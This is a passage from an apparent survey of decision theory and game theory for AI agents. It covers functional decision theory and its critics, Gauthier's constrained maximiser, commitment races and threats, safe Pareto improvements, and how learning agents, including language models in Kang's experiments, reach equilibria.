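where V is utility, P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. The CDT formula has the same shape, but a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the dependence in step 3 with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will show the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same function. If both are pink, that is only a correlation, and painting one green wouldn't change the other. An exact copy's choice or a good predictor's prediction is like the second calculator's answer, and a lesion that promotes smoking is like its colour. So an FDT agent smokes in Susan's position, and in the reference Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it compares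 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates.

The difference from EDT is clearer in a case where the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives. An EDT agent pays, because paying would show that the house is clean. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and homeowners who never pay have them just as often as those who do. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

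After making an observation, a CDT agent rules out the possibilities that conflict with it. An FDT agent instead switches to the variable for its output given that observation, and still considers how this output affects the chance of making the observation at all. It therefore pays the driver after reaching the city. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent selects whole policies, which makes FDT updateless. Wei Dai had combined the same two ideas in 2009 under the name "updateless decision theory".

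Their main argument for FDT is that it gets better results, since agents that predictably pay the driver survive. They add that CDT agents would bind themselves to pay if they could, and ask why a rational agent should need to. They also note that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the money. An FDT agent doesn't need one, because it takes only one box even when it can see the million. Many people who would pay the driver find it absurd to leave the second box, although the two problems have the same structure.

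The first difficulty for real agents is practical. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and no agent of limited size can do that.

### The bomb, and the trouble with impossible suppositions

The best-known counterexample to functional decision theory (FDT) comes from MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last man alive must take one of two open boxes, and he can see what is in each. Left contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him and put the bomb in Left only if she expected him to take Right. She left a note saying she expected him to take Right, and she makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. An FDT agent takes Left and burns, because if its decision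 procedure selected Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of each option's outcome to choose the option with the best outcome.

The researcher Abram Demski replied that we should judge the policy by the probabilities that define the problem. Before the prediction, a man who would take Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, and a man who would take Right is almost sure to lose $100, so Left is the better policy unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill objected that by this standard someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches should keep choosing them after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, even by her old probabilities, is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich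 objection, but MacAskill can accept the arithmetic about the bomb and still deny that it matters to a man who already knows where the bomb is.

Another commenter asked what the simulated man saw. If he saw no bomb, he took Left, so a real man who sees one knows that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and an updateless agent would take Right. If the simulated man did see a bomb, the real one can't tell which of the two he is. Someone who cares only about himself, whichever he is, would still take Right, since nothing he does as a simulation can hurt him. Updateless theories can't represent that kind of selfishness, because they assign utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone as "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for people but not for AI systems, which don't need to be selfish in this way.

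MacAskill also asks which predictors count as running an agent's decision procedure. In one example, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only the participant's nationality. She isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, like a CDT agent. Neal would approve of that choice, but FDT then loses much of the appeal it drew from Newcomb's problem. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours would leave one out, and leave one out wherever ours would show one. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean.

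The deeper difficulty is in step 2. If a procedure outputs "cooperate", that is a mathematical truth, so an agent considering a different output has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that mathematicians make such suppositions only to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein had already found this problem in a method that rates a program's options by searching for proofs of the form "if the program outputs this, it gets that". For example, a program might always output Low in a game where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The search can find a proof that the program never outputs Medium, and therefore also a proof that if the program outputs Medium, it gets 3. The method may then rate Medium as the best option.

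Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no good account of such suppositions. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people can think about how others predict them. This partly answers the worry while an agent doesn't yet know what it will do, but helps less once it does. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given act, since that involves no impossibility.

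This gap matters more for AI agents than the bomb case does. FDT gives a definite answer when we are told what depends on the procedure, as with an exact copy. But the two haulage agents are only near-copies, and nobody has a general method for working out how one agent's action would differ if the other's procedure had a different output.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier made a related argument about morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Schwarz names as a forerunner of FDT. He compared two dispositions. A plain maximiser always takes the act that is best for itself, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser if it could recognise other agents' dispositions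 well enough.

In the reference game, let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other with probability p and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a plain one for its own kind with probability q, and the plain one then exploits it. The expected payoffs are

Constrained: r × [3p + (1 − p)] + (1 − r) × (1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

Plain: r × [4q + (1 − q)] + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 + 3rq

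The constrained disposition pays better when 2rp exceeds (1 + 2r)q, that is, when

p/q > (1 + 2r)/(2r)

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do at least as well as plain ones only when recognition (probability p) is at least twice as likely as exploitation (probability q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and plain ones 1.3. If q rises to 0.5, plain maximisers do better, averaging 1.75 to the constrained maximisers' 1.55.

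The required ratio is 6 when a tenth of the population is constrained and 51 when a hundredth is, so the disposition is hard to establish among strangers. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, the ratio must exceed 1.5. People have to judge character from faces and reputations, whereas agents that can read one another's code could bring p close to 1 and q close to 0.

The calculation shows at most that the disposition is worth having. When two constrained maximisers have recognised each other and are about to move, either would get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. MacAskill rejects that step. He thinks a causal theorist can assess anything by its effects, including characters, rules and acts, and so may conclude that one should become a cooperator even though each act of cooperation is irrational. Yudkowsky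 and Soares reply that a theory that advises agents to stop following it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she chooses the agent's disposition, and on the figures above she should build a constrained maximiser even under CDT. The dispute still matters for an agent that has already been built, because it concerns whether a perfectly rational agent would carry out the plan or look for a way to escape it at the last moment.

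Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. In the reference game, ordinary causal reasoning leads an agent to cooperate if it values the other player's gains more than a third as much as its own. But such an agent also cooperates with plain maximisers, which exploit it every time.

### Threats and commitment races

Dispositions can also serve to extract concessions. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives these payoffs:

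| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

No action is dominant here. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which each drives on with probability 1/10. In the third, they crash on average once in a hundred games, and each driver's average payoff is −0.1.

A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window, in full view, does better. The other driver must now choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves and she gets 1. But he has the same reason to throw out his own wheel. If both do it before either sees the other do it, they crash and get −10 each. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may likewise rush to commit themselves to carrying out threats.

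*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the agents most exposed to such races as those that care only about the consequences of their present options, and not, for example, about whether somebody's malice left them with those options. Such an agent gives way to any commitment it learns about before making its own, which rewards others for committing early. Being early depends on who learns about whom rather than on clock time, so skill at prediction can be a handicap. Soares and Fallenstein repeat an example by Vladimir Slepnev in which a person and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person reasons that the predictor will foresee her choice, so she writes 9, and the predictor, having foreseen this, writes 1.

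Openness has mixed effects. Clifton notes that a country which watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But a driver in a game of chicken gains little by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

An agent can protect itself by becoming known for ignoring threats. Suppose a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay when the demand arrives, so they attract demands. An FDT agent compares the policy of always paying, which loses $1,000, with the policy of never paying, which loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. Refusing is better if she makes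 that mistake less than 0.1% of the time.

Schwarz considers the policy of refusing blackmail insane when the threat has already been made, the demand is for $1 and the alternative is ruin. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He would instead give the agent enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, which deters the same blackmailers.

Soares and Fallenstein show that even a capable CDT agent may not fix this weakness by rewriting itself. Suppose a researcher has stolen a trading agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he concludes from the code that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to make itself unable to pay. But a CDT agent believes that nothing it does now can affect what he finds in the old code. If it is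 sure he will conclude that it will pay, it expects him to release the virus whatever it does, and it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. It would therefore keep its ability to pay, even if that cost it another $49 million.

Refusing to pay deters only people who threaten because they expect payment. A blackmailer who has committed to threatening everyone, whether or not she predicts they will pay, will still threaten agents that have committed never to pay, and both sides will be worse off.

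### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can make binding agreements could try to negotiate to avoid the crash, but they may disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement to get around this problem. It is an agreement that leaves no agent worse off than it would have been without the agreement, however the original game would have gone.

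Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a different version of Chicken as an example in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If both players dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, the darer gets 5 and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average, but a player who expects to dare successfully would refuse the toss.

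Player 2 also has a third action, conceding, which gives Player 1 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so neither expects a concession. The players can use it by agreement, though. They commit themselves to writing "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, revealing the papers together, and then doing whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of words:

| Words (Player 1, Player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
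|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. A utility scale has no fixed zero or unit, so for an idealised agent the new game poses the same problem as the old one. If the players choose as they would have in the old game, at least one gains and neither loses, so they don't need to agree about who would have backed down.

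The agreement depends on the players being able to bind themselves jointly and, in this example, to transfer utility. They must also never choose dominated actions, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses the term "outcome correspondence" for assumptions like the last one, which link a result in one game to a result in another. That assumption is plausible for idealised agents, but a real agent might dare more often once a clash costs 2 instead of 9. If two players who would both have swerved now both write "dare", each gets −2 instead of 3.

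*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a different construction, in which programs play for the agents and "renegotiate" only after their default choices have led to a bad outcome.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tried their methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe improvements larger and much more common. But players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the example, the same actions and payments would also let them add 1 to every original payoff instead. A player who expects to dare while the other swerves would prefer that agreement, since it yields 6 instead of 5. A player who expects to swerve while the other dares would prefer the first agreement, which yields 3 instead of 2.

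## When ideal agents should be expected to reach equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. This explains why players in equilibrium would stay there, but not how they would get there. They choose at the same time, so each must already have correct expectations about the others, and reasoning without error does not guarantee this.

### What rationality alone predicts

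A CDT agent in the reference Prisoner's Dilemma needs no expectations, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. The trust game takes one more step. An investor decides whether to invest with a partner, and at the same time the partner decides whether to share the returns. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, with the investor's first:

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
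| Invest | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Don't invest | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The partner does better by keeping the returns whether the investor invests (20 against 10) or not (4 against 2), so sharing is dominated. The investor has no dominant action. If she thinks the partner will share with probability q, investing is worth 10q and not investing is worth 6q + 4(1 − q), so she should invest when q exceeds 1/2. But if she knows the partner's payoffs and that he is rational, q is zero and she doesn't invest. Each then gets 4, although both would have got 10 if she had invested and he had shared.

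In this method, called iterated elimination of dominated actions, one crosses out every dominated action and repeats the process on the smaller game that remains. Each round requires another layer of knowledge. In a small version of the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives that price minus $2. Whatever the other player does, usually naming $4 and occasionally $2 earns more on average than naming $5, so a rational player never names $5. A player who knows that the other is rational can then rule out $4 in the same way, and one more layer of knowledge rules out $3, so both name $2.

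When these layers continue without end, the players have common knowledge of rationality. This justifies iterated elimination and nothing more, and in many games elimination removes no actions. In the stag hunt, based on a story by Rousseau, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 either way. Suppose Ann hunts stag because she expects Bob to, while Bob hunts hare because he expects Ann to hunt hare. Both choices are rational given those expectations, and the expectations are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. But Ann gets 0 and would have got 3 by hunting hare, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

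Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that the expectations of two players form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. If Ann knows how likely Bob thinks she is to hunt stag, and knows that he is rational, she can expect him to choose only a best reply to that belief. Bob can reason the same way about Ann, so each expects only best replies to the other's expectations, which is what an equilibrium requires. With three or more players, the result also requires that the players start from a common prior and that their expectations be common knowledge.

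Ann therefore made her mistake because she didn't know that Bob expected her to hunt hare, not because she reasoned badly. Ideal reasoning alone doesn't give agents such facts, so they need a source for them, such as a convention, a conversation or a history of dealing with each other.

### Too many equilibria

Even players who know they will reach an equilibrium may not know which one, which theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection. The stag hunt has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. (In a third, each hunts stag with probability 75%.) Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure that the other will hunt stag too.

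Repeating a game makes the problem worse, although it also makes cooperation possible. Suppose two players repeat the reference Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ can reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be a next round. Under the grim trigger strategy, a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Against a player using it, the two main options are worth

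Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defect now and forever: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is 1/3 or more. At δ = 1/2, for example, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by switching back alone.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the better-known strategy tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, lacks this second property. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. The other retaliates, and they then take turns exploiting each other, so the retaliator gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. If the retaliator overlooked the mistake, it would get 3 in every round, which is worth more whenever δ exceeds 1/3. The patience that players need to cooperate under tit for tat therefore also makes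 them unwilling to carry out its punishments.

Cooperation of this kind also depends on uncertainty about when the game ends. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since no later round remains in which to punish defection. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, but there are many others. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that, if the players are patient enough, some equilibrium supports almost any average payoffs possible in the game, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. In the reference game, that minimum is 1. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in three rounds out of five. They would average 1.2 and 3.6 respectively, and the exploited player would accept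 this because the alternative is permanent defection, at 1 per round. Predicting that patient, rational players will reach an equilibrium therefore rules out very little.

Cooperative equilibria can also be brittle. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network learn of defections through their neighbours. As conditions gradually change, the largest group that can sustain cooperation may shrink suddenly from everyone to no one.

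### Learning to predict a learner

Repetition also gives players evidence about each other, so correct expectations might come from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a famous theorem to this effect in 1993. Their players know the game but not each other's strategies. Each player:

1. starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using,
2. updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and
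3. plays a best reply to the updated beliefs, taking all future rounds into account.

Suppose each player's initial distribution contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Then the players' predictions of future play converge to the truth, and they eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

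A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. "Update on what has happened, then play the best reply" is one such rule, so an opponent that learns this way is following a fixed strategy even though its actions change.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which the condition holds. Two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each believe that the other will cooperate until some round t, or until their opponent defects, and then defect forever. They also consider the strategy of never defecting first. A player with these beliefs does best by cooperating until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defecting forever. This strategy has the same form as the ones the players consider, so each player's beliefs cover what the other actually does. The two end up either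 cooperating forever or defecting forever.

The example fails if tit for tat is added to the list. A player who thinks the other may be using tit for tat can have reason to offer cooperation again after both have defected, and no strategy on the list does so. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain that simply adding the missing strategy isn't enough, because this changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. The list has to contain, from the start, the best replies to beliefs about the list itself.

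John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty is widespread. According to the summary in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), players can't in general keep a grain of truth and also play best replies after every possible history. The strategies they can learn to predict often don't overlap with the strategies that are optimal for them.

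An agent usually needs more computing power than anything it can predict. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a standard model of an ideal learning agent, assigns positive probability to every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable. It therefore assigns no probability to a world that contains another AIXI, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply when two AIXI agents interact.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

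Mutual prediction causes problems even in a single round. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if they match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to show heads, the second will foresee this and show tails. But the first will foresee that and show tails too, so no pair of choices is consistent. If each program instead tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

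Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, and in equilibrium each shows heads half the time. But it treats players as special objects outside the world they reason about. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that are ordinary programs in an environment of other programs. They gave these programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. Each question has the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", and M may itself consult the oracle. A reflective oracle obeys three rules:

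- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If it answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the second rule would require a definite no. The only consistent option is to answer yes exactly half the time, because the program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle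 satisfies the rules for all programs at once.

An agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the two actions. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it does and acts on the answer. In the reference Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 4 makes defecting better by 1/4 whatever the other player does. If action 1 is defection, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.625, the oracle must answer yes, and the agent defects. In matching pennies, a definite answer to either agent would lead to a contradiction, so the oracle answers both at random.

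Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. They follow CDT, since each considers changing its own action while holding the other's program fixed, and so they defect even against exact copies. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. In the stag hunt, both agents hunt stag under one oracle and hare under another. The agents' expectations match because they consult the same oracle, which determines the equilibrium they play.

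Leike and colleagues extended the construction to agents that interact over many rounds. They considered every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle could generate. An agent that is uncertain which of these environments it is in can use the same oracle to work out its best policy. Other such agents therefore consider its behaviour possible, so all of them have a grain of truth. No computer can implement the oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can make a series of guesses that converge to the answers of such an oracle, but nobody can tell how close the guesses are at any given time.

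If the agents know which game they are playing, and that the others are Bayesian too, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies. If they have to learn the rules as well, Bayesian agents can fail to reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each started out strongly believing that departing from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else.

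Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it tries things it would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use such a method, the probability that each is playing an almost optimal strategy converges to 1 in any computable environment. However, the agents learn only about situations that arise, so they may still respond badly in others.

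### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents in these theorems treat their own policy as separate from the world they are predicting. Meulemans and colleagues drop that separation. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour, other agents and everything else. In every round it takes the action that looks best, observes the result, and updates its beliefs on both the action and the result, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent learns about its environment only from the result.

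Updating on the action matters when the agent's behaviour is related to that of others. Suppose an embedded agent is about to play the reference game once. It gives probability 0.4 to a universe where both players cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.1 to each universe where only one cooperates. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the universes in which it defects, so the probability that the other player cooperates becomes 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while defecting, by the same reasoning, is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself and the other player separate would give the other player a 0.5 probability of cooperating whichever action it considered. It would prefer to defect, because defecting would be worth 2.5 and cooperating 1.5.

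The embedded agent chooses as EDT recommends. Meulemans and colleagues considered a causal version but rejected it because it would not allow cooperation in the same ways, and because today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities rather than the effects of interventions. These are good reasons for an engineer who wants cooperative agents or a realistic model of existing ones, but they would not persuade a causal decision theorist that the resulting choices are rational.

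The rule also needs a technical condition, which Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". The agent must assign positive probability to every action it could take, because it can't work out what would follow from an action it is certain it won't take.

The correlation in the example was an assumption, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that an ideal agent would expect some correlation from the start. A universe with two copies of one program takes less information to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs, so an agent that gives simpler universes higher probability will expect others to resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under one standard prior of this kind, the Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The amount may be very small, though, and they don't prove that the correlation is strong enough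 for an EDT agent to cooperate in the reference game.

Expecting similarity can also speed up learning. By a standard result, a Bayesian agent's total prediction error, over any number of rounds, is at most log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it first gave the truth. If the truth in the example is that both players cooperate, the agent with linked beliefs gave it probability 0.4, so its error is at most about 1.3 bits. The agent with separate beliefs gave it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its error is at most 2 bits. These are only upper limits, and linked beliefs slow learning when the agents are less alike than expected.

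Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Two agents in such an equilibrium may disagree about the correlation. In an embedded equilibrium, which is meant to replace Nash equilibrium, the policies are best replies given the agents' true similarities. (Theorists have proposed several other equilibria defined by similarity.)

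The main theorem is that, in repeated games where agents see each other's actions, embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. They reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues also construct agents that have the grain of truth, using reflective oracles and a new alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about worlds containing agents that use it.

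The equilibrium is only subjective because a grain of truth leads an agent to predict correctly what will happen, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent that has settled into defection gets no further evidence about how its opponent responds to cooperation. Two very similar agents could therefore keep defecting because each underestimates the similarity, so the theorem allows cooperation between similar agents but does not guarantee it.

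### Agents that sample instead of optimising

Kang's March 2026 paper brings the theory closer to existing AI agents. Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose a best reply to their beliefs, but language models pick their outputs partly at random, and experiments have found that they don't reliably maximise expected utility. In Kang's model, an agent instead guesses its opponent's strategy in each round, drawing each possible strategy with the probability it currently assigns to it, and plays a best reply to that guess alone.

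An agent that is fairly sure of its opponent's strategy loses little by guessing. Kang shows that, when payoffs are scaled between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two strategies drawn independently from the agent's beliefs would differ. If the agent gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02.

Kang's theorem states that if all players choose this way, then with probability 1 there comes a time after which their play stays arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof gets around Nachbar's result with an idea from Thomas Norman, that players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. It relies on these assumptions:

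- The players see all past actions and know the payoffs. (A second theorem lets them learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations.)
- At least one player could announce an action, let the others respond in their own interest, and still do no worse than the others could force on that player anyway. This excludes matching pennies, where announcing an action means losing.
- Each player draws from a finite menu of strategies that includes the one its opponent is actually using.
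- Play eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would call for a different response.
- The players carry out the plans they select.

The assumption about the menu is the hardest to accept. The opponent is also a guessing agent, so the menu must include the behaviour of an agent with a menu of its own. Leike and colleagues needed an oracle to resolve this same circularity, and Kang assumes that it is resolved. Kang also relies on earlier findings that language models update roughly as Bayesians do, but those findings come from stable settings, while a learning opponent keeps changing its behaviour.

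Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games:

- *Battle of the Sexes:* two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma:* mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator −5.
- *Promotions:* two firms choose between regular prices, a promotion and a price war, and can cooperate by taking turns to run promotions.
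- *Samaritan:* a helper decides whether to help someone who may then work or shirk.
- *Lemons:* a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy.

Two copies of the model played each game 20 times. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after the 200th and each later one. Kang compared three ways of choosing actions. In the first, the model picked an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then replied to it. In the third, it named a strategy the opponent might be following, and a separate procedure simulated several possible replies and selected the best.

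The first experiment measured how often the players were in some equilibrium in rounds 190 to 200. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in Lemons. The test was easy because it counted both one-round equilibria and the cooperative path of a repeated-game equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair passed as long as both players made the same move. The result fits another of Kang's theorems, which states that agents that look only one move ahead converge to an equilibrium of the single round, which is mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

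In the second experiment, the prompt described a cooperative equilibrium and told each player to expect the other to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, an exploited player was to defect for three rounds and then cooperate again. In all five games, direct choice and one-step prediction followed the cooperative path 0% of the time, while the sampling method followed it at least 99.5% of the time.

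The difference is striking, but the sampling method had a lot of help from the prompt, which had already solved equilibrium selection, and from the simulations, which did the long-term planning. The experiment shows that a small model can sustain cooperation when it has a planner attached and good reason to expect cooperation. It doesn't establish that independently built agents would reach a cooperative equilibrium by themselves, especially since both players were copies of one model using the same method.

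The third experiment withheld the payoffs, so that each player had to infer its own from noisy rewards. The sampling method still led to some equilibrium at least 90% of the time in every game, while the other two methods fell to between 60% and 71% in some games. All three found the cooperative path harder to judge or follow than some equilibrium:

| Game | Direct choice | One-step prediction | Sampling |
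|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

Even after nearly 200 rounds, with the cooperative plan written in the prompt, the sampling players were off the path in more than a fifth of the rounds that Kang scored. Kang attributes the drop to the players having to learn the payoffs while coordinating with each other. The theorem guarantees that play eventually approaches equilibrium, but gives no limit on how many rounds that takes.

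## Choosing as if similar agents will do the same

To check for a Nash equilibrium, one asks whether any player would gain by changing strategy alone. When the players are alike, it may make more sense to ask whether a player would gain if the others changed in the same way. Theorists have developed this idea in four forms:

- Superrationality is a belief that other rational players will reason to the same conclusion.
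- Kantian equilibrium is a solution concept, meaning a rule that picks out certain outcomes of a game.
- Homo moralis is an agent with an unusual preference, which gives weight to what would happen if others acted as it does.
- Similarity equilibrium is a solution concept in which others copy a player's change of strategy with some probability.

All four can support cooperation in the reference Prisoner's Dilemma, but they lead to different choices in other games and against a player who is sure to defect.

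### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game he set twenty friends by letter. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice counted against all nineteen others. Mutual cooperation paid $3 each and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector got $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter thought they should reason as follows:

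1. All the players are rational, each relies on the others to be rational, each relies on the others to rely on this, and so on.
2. If reasoning settles the matter, it leads all of them to the same answer, just as all pupils who correctly divide 507 by 13 get 39.
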